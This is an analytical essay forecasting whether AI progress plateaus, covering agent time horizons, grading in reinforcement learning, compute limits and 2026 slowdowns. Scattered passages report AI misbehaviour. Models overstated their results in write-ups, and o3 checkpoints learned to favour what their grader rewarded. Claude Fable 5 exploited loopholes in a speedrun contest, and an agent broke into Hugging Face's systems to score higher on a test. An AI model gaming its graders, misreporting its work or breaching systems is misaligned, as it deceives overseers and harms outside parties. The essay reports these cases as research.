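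Requests that no agent could have fulfilled reduce the task length an agent appears able to handle, and the effect is larger at an 80% success rate than at lower rates. Suppose 15% of requests are hopeless because the researcher left out something essential or a tool was broken. To succeed on 80% of all requests, the agent has to complete 94% of the feasible ones. On METR's usual curve, tasks with 94% success are about a fifth as long as tasks with 80% success. The hopeless requests alone would therefore reduce the measured 80% length to about a fifth of its true value, and the 50% length to about two-thirds.

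Naam raised OpenAI's figure to 16 minutes to allow for this, and reports that uncertainty about the adjustment barely affects the conclusions. Yet such failures should arguably still count, because a good colleague would ask what an unclear request means, and an agent that builds the wrong thing instead needs supervision whoever was at fault. The adjustment makes sense for forecasting ability, but the lower figure may be better for forecasting how much supervision agents need.

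### Whether the gap is widening

OpenAI's own figures show agents improving quickly on longer jobs. In March, agents succeeded on 23% of two-to-four-hour jobs. In October, they succeeded on 35% of four-to-eight-hour jobs, which are twice as long. So the length of job they could complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. This would be true even if the estimated times were all off by the same factor.

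Drawing a curve like METR's through each month's two points gives a rough idea of growth at other success rates. The points are at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints of the two groups' ranges on a logarithmic scale.

| Success rate | Length in March | Length in October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1 h 34 min | 5 h 39 min | 4 months |
| 50% | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |

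At a 50% success rate, growth inside OpenAI was close to METR's recent benchmark pace, so there is little sign of a widening gap between the two. At an 80% success rate, growth was far slower, as Naam says. Both findings can hold because agents improved a lot on jobs they usually failed and less on jobs they usually completed. That would be a version of the plateau in reliability.

The bottom row is fragile, however, because it extends the curve from jobs of several hours to jobs of a quarter of an hour. If October's success rate on the longer jobs had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% length would be 28 minutes and its doubling time six months. Naam's comparison of June with October is weak for a different reason, since it covers only four months. At METR's recent pace, there would be slightly less than one doubling in that time, and a modest change in what researchers asked for could hide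 that growth. OpenAI also tightened its research environments midway through the period, which may have made some jobs harder to finish.

Changes in which tasks researchers delegate could distort all of these trends, in either direction. OpenAI warns that part of the improvement since March may come from researchers handing over different tasks, Infobae reports. For example, if agents always succeeded at 79% of monitoring jobs and 25% of inference code jobs, increasing monitoring from 10% to 40% of their work would raise their overall success rate from 30% to 47%, even though they had improved at neither. Monitoring was one of the uses that grew most noticeably between January and August.

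But researchers also began to hand over higher-level work as agents improved, which would lower the success rate and hide real gains. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that median use in the research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025, so the jobs of early 2026 came from people who were only starting to learn what agents could do. Tracking success rates for one kind of work over time would remove much of this uncertainty, and OpenAI could remove more by giving each new model the same set of past jobs.

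How much supervision agents need in the 2030s depends heavily on which trend in the table continues. The length of task they can complete with 80% success would have to double just over nine times to grow from 16 minutes to a working month of 160 hours. Agents would get there in 2030 if each doubling took five months, but not until 2041 if each took 19 months. In the slower case, people would spend all of the 2030s checking work that agents could often, but not reliably, do alone.

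## Work that can be checked and work that needs judgement

OpenAI's researchers credited models with carrying out ideas far more often than with coming up with them. This may be partly because developers train the models with reinforcement learning, which needs a score for every attempt. A program can score a proof or a piece of code much more easily than a decision about what to study next. If that difference persists, progress could partly plateau in the 2030s, with AI far outperforming people in fields where work is easy to check but still needing close supervision elsewhere.

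### Why the score matters

In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same problem many times. A program gives each attempt a reward r, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so nobody has to write out a solution. Training then makes each attempt more or less likely in proportion to r − r̄, where r̄ is the average reward for that problem. If every attempt gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that problem, so developers look for problems that the model solves only some of the time and move on to harder ones as it improves.

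Suppose an imperfect grader replaces the program, accepting a share a of good attempts and a share f of bad ones. If the model's true success rate is p, its average reward is f + (a − f)p. A perfect checker has a − f = 1, and a smaller difference weakens the signal. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested AI graders on 327 research proposals. With ordinary prompts, they accepted 91% of the proposals experts considered sound, but also 65% of those experts considered unsound, so a − f was about 0.26. If one attempt in ten were sound, only about 14% of the attempts such a grader accepted would be sound.

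Random grading errors average out over enough attempts, but training reinforces whatever a grader consistently accepts by mistake. Stricter grading only partly fixes this. Harsher prompts raised the share of unsound proposals that graders caught from 35% to 85%, but a combined measure of accuracy on sound and unsound proposals rose only from 49% to 57%, so the graders must also have rejected many sound ones.

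The speed of feedback also matters. A test suite may return a result within a minute, which allows about half a million sequential rounds of trial and error a year, while a business decision that takes six months to prove right or wrong allows only two. Running many trials in parallel provides more data per round but does not increase the number of rounds.

A checker is also useful after training. An agent with a 1-in-200 chance of finding a proof on each independent attempt has a 99% chance of finding it within 1,000 attempts, and the checker will identify it. If a grader accepted most failures instead, someone would have to read hundreds of wrong proofs.

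In *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?*, Naam expects "narrow superintelligence" in fields where machines can generate unlimited training data, check it almost perfectly and work entirely in software. Formal mathematics and parts of programming meet these conditions, but most management, policy and experimental science do not.

### Mathematics and computer science in 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers. It states that certain points where the zeta function equals zero all lie on a single line. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of it he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic.

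The communities that maintain Lean and its main library certified the proof a day later. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they used several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect argument. A checker can only confirm that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, so the reviewers also had to check that this statement was the Riemann hypothesis. That took human judgement, but very little compared with reading the proof. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that a month earlier the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested that people and AI might solve the problem by 2050.

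In October OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of theoretical computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition in a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. Trying every choice of values takes 2ⁿ steps. Cleverer methods had reduced the base of the exponential, but the hypothesis held that the number of steps would always grow exponentially with n. The refutation is an algorithm that takes 2^o(n) steps, where o(n) grows more slowly than n. It came with a machine-checked Lean proof, and Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) records that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

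These were the most famous of many such results. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record was four in a year, so the new pace was sixteen times as fast. Counterexamples, which can be easier to search for than proofs, made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

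A ranking by mentions measures how much attention a problem gets, not its difficulty or value. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) made a similar point in August, finding that mathematical discovery had probably sped up but that the value of AI's contributions was hard to quantify. The ranking does avoid counting thousands of minor results, but at the same pace its remaining 68 problems would last only about a year. A falling count in 2028 would therefore not be evidence of a plateau.

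### How much people guided the results

Alpöge and Claude worked on the Riemann hypothesis for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge chose the starting point, Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of an analogous result in an easier area of mathematics. As Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains, Stepanov's proof uses a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.

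From there Claude did most of the work. Alpöge wrote in his note on the proof that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Hot Air, *Mathematician Claims to Have Solved the Riemann Hypothesis With AI Help*, 2026). He also admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. So a person with exceptional training picked the direction, and the AI then went beyond his expertise.

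Refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis took less guidance. Anthropic produced its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and says an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. But researchers had stated the conjecture precisely more than two decades earlier, and everyone in the field knew it mattered, so an AI did not need to judge whether the question was worth asking.

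In other cases nobody can separate the AI's contributions from people's. Epoch AI's *Open Problems* counts a problem as solved by AI only if the core ideas unambiguously came from AI. Epoch AI declined to count one solution partly because an author credited people with some of the key mathematical decisions.

Claude's mathematics has also been stronger than its explanations. In August Alpöge announced a result about the geometry of the six-dimensional sphere in a nearly 100-page paper he wrote using Claude. Mohammed Abouzaid, a geometer at Stanford, complained to Quanta Magazine that the paper was "poorly written". No program checks whether a mathematician can learn from an argument in the way Lean checks whether it is correct.

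Still, these results blur the line between checkable work and judgement. To find a long proof, a model must repeatedly decide which line of argument deserves more effort, and no program scores those decisions individually. Training on final answers can apparently teach that kind of judgement, if those answers arrive quickly and a machine can check them. The harder cases for AI are decisions whose results arrive late, cost a lot to obtain or depend on what other people find valuable.

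### Tests of research judgement

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that humans had recently developed and the models had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the method, so their scores are weak evidence on whether models have become better at inventing methods.

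A computer can measure the size of that gain, so the models did not fail because they lacked a score. They more likely failed because each experiment was expensive and few of the possible ideas were good. This weakens the simple version of the partial plateau, because current models also fail at some work that can be checked. It also means that developers could train models on such tasks if they had enough compute.

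In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested work that is much harder to score. They gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a tabular model has changed in character. The agent had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model and a separate budget for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

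The agents did all of the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing, although nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. But the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed ideas much like the authors' own first attempts, but dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours after testing them on small or artificial datasets. One agent had planned to spend at least 36 hours exploring three methods, but settled on the first after five hours. Both agents spent less than half of their $3,000.

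Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers might also have preferred their own approach to the question. Neither bias is likely to explain scores this low, since the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance either. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced nearly all the failures, so the problem was not specific to one company's model.

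Other researchers have tried to test judgement separately from the rest of the work. *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), tests whether a model can choose the better of two AI safety proposals, as labelled by experts. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. With so few pairs, a score of 60% is uncertain by about ten points either way, so the rerun is weak evidence that models had got worse. But such low scores would be very unlikely if any of the newer models had reached the human level.

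*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals, based only on literature up to 2025, with papers researchers published in 2026. The models chose the same tasks and general methods as the researchers, but rarely the same concrete approaches. This comparison alone could penalise original ideas, which would also match no human paper, but experts in a blind review rated the AI proposals with no human counterpart lowest.

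*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) had models rank their own proposed experiments. The models' top choices beat a random pick, but Kanke could not show that they beat the first experiment each model had written down. AI auditors judged the value of the experiments, so the result depends on how reliable their judgements are. If the result holds up, models can produce many worthwhile experiments without being much good at choosing between them.

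### Evidence that judgement is improving

The best evidence against a plateau in judgement comes from Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026). They gave each model eight problems in AI research and let it design experiments and interpret the results, while a separate, fixed AI wrote all the code. Human experts worked under the same conditions. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing time on one chip, and they judged the models against the best human attempt on each problem.

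Jaffe and Sherburn measured judgement by how little compute a model needed to match the expert's result. A model that matched the expert's score with 20 hours of compute instead of 40 had a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The multiplier of the leading models had doubled every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

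Without adjusting for compute, the models' final scores relative to the experts' doubled every 14.6 months throughout, which is far from flat but shows no acceleration. Newer models reached a good result much sooner, while the quality of their final results improved at the same pace as before.

*TasteVal* and the study by Kirgis and colleagues are easy to reconcile because they set different kinds of task. Every problem in *TasteVal* has a number to improve and gives quick feedback, which Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge may overstate how much research taste AI can automate. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide what would count as a good answer. Models have thus become good at choosing experiments when they can track their progress with a score, a trend that has been measured. They remain poor at noticing that they are working on the wrong thing, an ability for which there is no measured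 trend.

### Training on work that has no checker

Developers have two main ways to extend reinforcement learning to work that a program cannot score. One is a rubric, a list of criteria that an AI grader applies to each attempt. The other is a learned reward model. People compare pairs of answers, A and B, and developers train a model R to predict their choices:

P(people prefer A to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B))

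R then serves as the reward. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) describes reward models of this kind, trained on scientists' ratings of hypotheses.

Either method works only as well as the grader can tell good attempts from bad. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) found that people sided with a rubric-based judge on 63% of the pairs where it disagreed with a baseline judge, which was not significantly better than chance. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) found that GPT-4.1's scores for research proposals were closer on average to a human panel's scores than individual reviewers' scores were. But AI judges did not consistently separate the stronger proposals from the weaker ones. A grader can achieve a small average error by giving every attempt a middling score, but then the difference between each score and the average, r − r̄, is close to zero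 and provides almost no training signal. GPT-4.1 is an old model, so newer graders may well be better.

A more hopeful result from Kirgis and colleagues is that the AI reviewers their agents consulted noticed many of the same faults as the human experts. If AI can recognise bad research better than it can do good research, developers could use the reviews as a reward in training. However, both papers were bad, so the reviewers may reject everything. The reviewers also listed the fatal flaws alongside minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach.

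Hobbs and colleagues found that gains from reinforcement learning carry over less well than gains from pretraining, which suggests that skill spreads only partly to work without a special grader. Scores on the Remote Labor Index, where people judge the work, have risen sixfold, so progress has not been confined to automatically scored tasks. How much of that rise came from transfer is unclear, because developers may have used rubrics to train models on similar freelance work. The remaining gap is also large. In November Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and *Our latest work* reports that none met its standard for an employee, including the two that topped its capabilities index.

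The main danger in training against a grader is that the model learns what the grader favors. Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader favored one behavior and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose the behavior they had been taught the grader favored.

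Models can exploit loopholes even when a task has a precise score. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image classifier as quickly as possible, in which Claude Fable 5 led both in speed and in exploiting loopholes. In *TasteVal*, by contrast, an AI auditor found no cheating in the official submissions of Opus 5.5 or three other leading models. Such cheating is fairly easy to find and punish when the rules are exact. But when a rubric is used to judge research, a plausible but empty paper may break no rule, and a person has to read it closely to see that it is empty. Better graders would therefore reduce the need for supervision, while graders that models learn to fool would increase it.

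### What would show that judgement has stopped improving

The existing tests are too small to detect a plateau in judgement. If two models each took a test of 92 pairs like *TASTE*, and their results were independent, the second model's true accuracy would have to be about 20 percentage points higher for the test to detect the improvement reliably (with 80% power at the 5% significance level). The gap between the best model and people is only 17 points, so the test might well fail to detect a model's improvement from 60% to the human level. Detecting a gain of 5 points would take about 1,500 pairs.

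A convincing test would give successive generations of models the same large, secret set of research decisions. It would score their choices by what happened when researchers ran the experiments, because experts' preferences may be wrong and, as *TASTE* shows, experts disagree. A score that levelled off near 77% on *TASTE* might only mean that the models had reached the highest score the labels allow. If scores levelled off at 60% for two or three years while those in mathematics and programming kept rising, that would be evidence of a real plateau. The evidence would be stronger if developers had spent heavily on training judgement in that time and had given the models as much time and money as they could use.

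Repeating the work of Kirgis and colleagues would test whole projects in the same way. They plan to try newer models on a larger set of papers. If the models of 2029 could do all of the engineering but the people who wrote several dozen papers still gave them scores of 1 or 2, the case for a partial plateau would be strong. The opinions of people who work with the models are less precise but available sooner. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, one of OpenAI's pretraining researchers still claimed in November to be better than AI at recognising which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure that this would last long.

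## Limits on compute, data and money, and deliberate delay

AI systems improved at both checkable work and judgement while developers spent several times more on them each year. Spending cannot grow at that rate indefinitely, so a shortage of inputs is one of the most concrete reasons to expect slower progress. Growth in several inputs could slow around 2030 even without a deliberate decision to slow it, and companies or governments could also restrict these inputs on purpose.

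### What more compute buys

Developers use compute to train models, to run the experiments that lead to better training methods, and to serve customers. More training compute brings steeply diminishing returns. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose developers used nearly the same methods for every size. Their estimate implies that doubling the training compute lengthened a model's time horizon by about 37%. Doubling the horizon would therefore take 4.6 times the compute if nothing else improved. Better methods account for part of the growth in time horizons, but researchers need compute to find those too.

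### How far the inputs can grow by 2030

In September 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concluded that recent growth in every main input could continue until 2030. The table gives its estimates.

| Input | Growth per year | On trend by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the largest training runs | 4 to 5 times | 10²⁹ operations, 1,000 times the largest runs of 2025 |
| Hardware cost of a leading cluster | 1.9 times | About $200 billion |
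| Power for the largest training runs | 2.1 times | About 10 gigawatts |
| Training data | 2.7 times | All public human-written text, possibly sooner |
| Installed capacity of leading AI chips | 2.3 times | About 60 times the 2025 level |

The newer figures in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, are similar. Training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

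Training runs can grow faster than the supply of chips only by taking a larger share of it. In 2025, a leading run used about 2.5% of installed capacity while it was under way. If runs grow fivefold a year and capacity grows 2.5-fold, that share doubles every year and reaches 80% in 2030.

Companies face the same limit. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, they will use about 80% of it within five years. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as chip production allows. To keep quadrupling it, spending would have to grow about 2.7-fold each year, even if the compute available per dollar rose by 49% a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, annual spending would pass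 $19 trillion in 2030, more than a tenth of the world's output. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. It expects compute growth to slow without progress hitting a "wall", because companies can keep training new models with a fixed amount of compute.

*Slowdown After 2028* puts the turning point at a similar date. By its figures, the raw computing power of a leading training system grew about 160-fold between 2022 and 2026. Individual chips became about 8 times faster, and developers used about 19 times as many of them. Cost rises in direct proportion to the number of chips, so growth in that number has to slow when budget growth does.

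Construction time could slow growth even if the money is available. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. A company can rent a few hundred chips immediately, but a very large data centre takes two to three years to build and a new chip factory takes four to five. On this estimate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030. The slowdown has not appeared in spending yet. The estimate started from growth of 2.2 times a year at OpenAI, but the company's president later testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure.

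Electricity looks less restrictive than it did. The record power capacity of a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At that pace, the largest sites, now approaching one gigawatt, would reach 10 gigawatts in about 2029. Developers can also spread a training run across several sites, so they need less power at each one.

Data limits are harder to assess. The stock of public human-written text is between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ tokens (word fragments), and training runs could exhaust it before 2030. Images, video and audio might expand the stock tenfold, but if training datasets grow 2.7 times a year, that would delay exhaustion by only a little over two years. Text generated by models might add more. For the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, tens of millions of tokens of human-provided problems led to trillions of tokens of generated training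 data. This method works best for problems with checkable answers, so a shortage of text would restrict progress most in fields where answers are hard to check, which is where a partial plateau is already most likely.

Memory chips are already scarce. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of available memory capacity (Android Authority, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, December 2026). AI companies could therefore at most double their share by outbidding the makers of phones and computers. Beyond that, they would need new factories or designs that use less memory.

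### A model of slower compute growth

Whitfill and colleagues, one of whom works at METR, built a small economic model to estimate how slower compute growth would affect time horizons. Let C be training compute, E the compute used for experiments, and A the efficiency of current methods, so that doubling A gives the same result with half the training compute. The time horizon Y depends on the product of A and C. Efficiency improves according to

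dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and a larger β means that improvements become harder to find as methods get better. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. The growth rate of the horizon is then

growth of Y = ε × (growth of C + λ/β × growth of E)

where ε is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1%. Growth rates here are logarithmic. If C and E grow together, horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, and halving one halves the other.

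The paper puts ε at 0.454 and cites an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. With compute growing fourfold a year, these values give a doubling time of 6.8 months, close to METR's long-run figure of seven months. The other rows of this table use the same values.

| What happens to compute | Doubling time of the horizon | Doublings in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 4 times a year | 7 months | 18 |
| Grows 2 times a year | 14 months | 9 |
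| Training runs stop growing, experiments still grow 4 times a year | 14 months | 9 |
| Spending stays flat, chips improve 49% a year | 2 years | 5 |
| Neither training nor experiments grow | Lengthens every year | 2 to 3 |

Only the scenario in the bottom row comes close to a plateau. In it, researchers keep finding improvements with the compute they have, but more and more slowly. The horizon triples in ten years if λ is 1 and grows sixfold if λ is 0.5.

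Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, under which growth slows from about 2028. They forecast that models will reach a one-month (160-hour) horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, so reaching 160 hours takes about six more doublings. At seven months each, these would end in early 2029. About four of them fit in before 2028, so for the forecast of 2033 to hold, the other two must take roughly two and a half years each.

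More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress they require falls in the slow period. The one-month horizon at 80% success is delayed by seven years.

The 50% case is already out of date. METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at at least 16 hours in April 2026, while seven-month doublings from GPT-5 would have given about five hours. If the horizon keeps doubling every seven months from 16 hours, it will reach one month in spring 2028, around when the projected slowdown begins. The slowdown would then delay longer tasks instead. If each later doubling took two and a half years, the horizon would reach a full working year in about 2037 rather than 2030.

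The model's reliability depends mostly on how it links compute to algorithmic progress. It treats experiments as the only input to that progress, which rules out a feedback loop in which AI labour speeds up research without more chips. Including human researchers as an input makes little difference, since halving compute growth would then cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. A separate check found that the largest Llama and Qwen models gained slightly less from extra compute than a linear trend predicts. Allowing for this raised the delay in reaching a one-week horizon from two years to seven.

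The historical record only weakly tests whether growth in compute drives growth in time horizons. Both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so anything else that grew steadily would fit the horizons just as well. Horizons have grown faster since 2023, doubling every 4.3 months, but training compute kept growing at close to its usual rate. Something besides total compute must have contributed to the speedup, and reinforcement learning is the leading candidate.

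### Whether reinforcement learning gave a one-time boost

Reinforcement learning used to take a tiny part of the training budget, so developers could increase it very quickly without a matching increase in the total. If its share rises from 1% to 50% in two years while total training compute grows fivefold a year, compute for reinforcement learning grows 1,250-fold. In the next two years, with the share fixed at 50%, it grows only 25-fold. If the fast progress since 2024 came from this rising share, it should slow once the share stops rising. *Slowdown After 2028* lists uncertainty about this kind of training as a reason for caution, alongside limits on compute and data.

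The argument's arithmetic is sound, but progress had not slowed by November 2026. That month, Epoch AI reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on its capabilities index. The earlier trend for reasoning models, 14 points a year, predicted about 167.5, starting from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025. The record also rose 11.5 points in the five months after Claude Fable 5, about twice the usual pace. Each score is uncertain by about three points, so the size of the speed-up is unclear, but these figures are very hard to reconcile with a slowdown.

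It is unclear when the boost will end, because companies do not publish how they divide their training compute, so outsiders cannot tell how much room remains. Hardware may also have given reinforcement learning a temporary boost. Most of its compute goes on generating attempts, which is the same work as running a finished model for customers. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while ordinary computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

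Much of that gain came from one generation of Nvidia chips. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a news report on the same research, replacing an H200 chip with a GB300 raises this capacity eightfold, but moving from the GB300 to the VR200 should raise it only about 2.2-fold. These capacities are calculated, and in one test the GB300 delivered about half its calculated capacity.

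If both boosts ran out together, progress might return to 6 index points a year, the rate for models that do not reason step by step.

### Money, share prices and installed chips

Investors will pay for more compute only while they expect a return. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026). Quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from 144% to 47%. If it stayed at 47%, revenue would grow 4.7-fold a year, faster than the 3.5-fold annual rise in training costs that Epoch AI reports. But the company had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, or 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so it has already committed much of its future revenue growth.

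Some of those payments do not depend on demand. An earlier draft of Anthropic's prospectus listed at least $518 billion in compute commitments, and about 80% of that was payable whether or not the company used the capacity, according to Inc. Russia's summary of a Reuters report. Such contracts keep construction going through a short fall in demand, but they could ruin the buyer if the fall is long.

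Investors might keep funding AI even if progress slowed. Matt Murphy of Menlo Ventures, an early investor in Anthropic, argues that a 20% to 30% drop in the pace of model improvement would not change the economics of the business, because the shortage is of compute, not intelligence. He has a financial interest in this view, since his firm's stake in Anthropic was worth about $14 billion, but the argument is plausible because existing models could still be used for many more tasks.

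Lenders have also been willing to fund AI compute so far. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Most of that debt depends on backing from financially stronger companies. The chip designer Broadcom promised to cover losses on $30 billion of loans for chips, and Google gave similar support to loans for data centres. Lenders charged 5.75% on the largest block of loans backed by Broadcom and 8.5% on a riskier $4.5 billion without its backing. Epoch AI concluded in August that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth.

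AI shares in general fell soon afterwards. The Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5% on 5 November, to about 12% below its October record, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). 24/7 Wall St. reported in December that an index of chip makers had lost a quarter of its value over October and November. But investors had not stopped supplying money. Anthropic's flotation on 19 November raised $81.3 billion, the most of any flotation in history, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

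A fall in share prices reduces the amount of compute only if it leads buyers to cancel orders, and even then with a long delay. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so cancellations at the end of 2026 would mostly affect sites due in 2028 or later. A fall in orders also doesn't reduce the compute already running. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so buyers added two thirds of the year-end total that year. Ignoring chips that wear out, the stock would have tripled again by the end of 2028 if they had then kept buying the same amount each year, and doubled if they had bought half as much. The computing power of chips sold each quarter is therefore the figure to watch, and it was still growing 2.5-fold a year in Epoch AI's November update.

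### The delays of 2026

Companies also began to slow themselves down in 2026. In July an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced OpenAI to pause model training. OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning that summer lasted two weeks. In September the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it fell short in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Research continued, and OpenAI released a better successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, weeks after the planned release of GPT-6.1.

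Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted time to secure the model's weights against theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident prompted the decision. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

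Anthropic's postponement of a run from November to January does little to delay AI progress. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario. In the group's model, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, so the January run can use better methods than a November run would have.

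Outsiders also cannot check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only Anthropic knew the original date, and that its October prospectus had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month". The claim may still be true, since misleading investors in a prospectus is illegal, but rivals cannot rely on a pause they cannot verify. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made the same complaint about Anthropic's earlier slowdowns, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing".

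Waiting periods have a larger effect. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving capabilities, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project estimates that the longer wait would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. The delay is short because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

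No US federal law yet forces a slowdown. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but it is a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. A moratorium on data centres in one state, such as New York's, mostly moves construction elsewhere unless many other states follow.

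### How long and how wide a restraint would have to be

If the time horizon normally doubles every seven months, a restraint could limit it to one doubling in a decade only by stopping development almost completely for nine years and five months. A six-week halt to all research every year would lengthen the doubling time only from seven months to about eight.

The pause in the most ambitious plan under discussion would also be much shorter than a decade. The AI Futures Project's "AI 2040: Plan A" proposes that the United States and China pause frontier research together, and Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes the pause as lasting a couple of years. If progress then resumed at its old pace, there would still be about 14 doublings in the remaining eight years of the decade. Lifland argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, which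 would come closer to a plateau.

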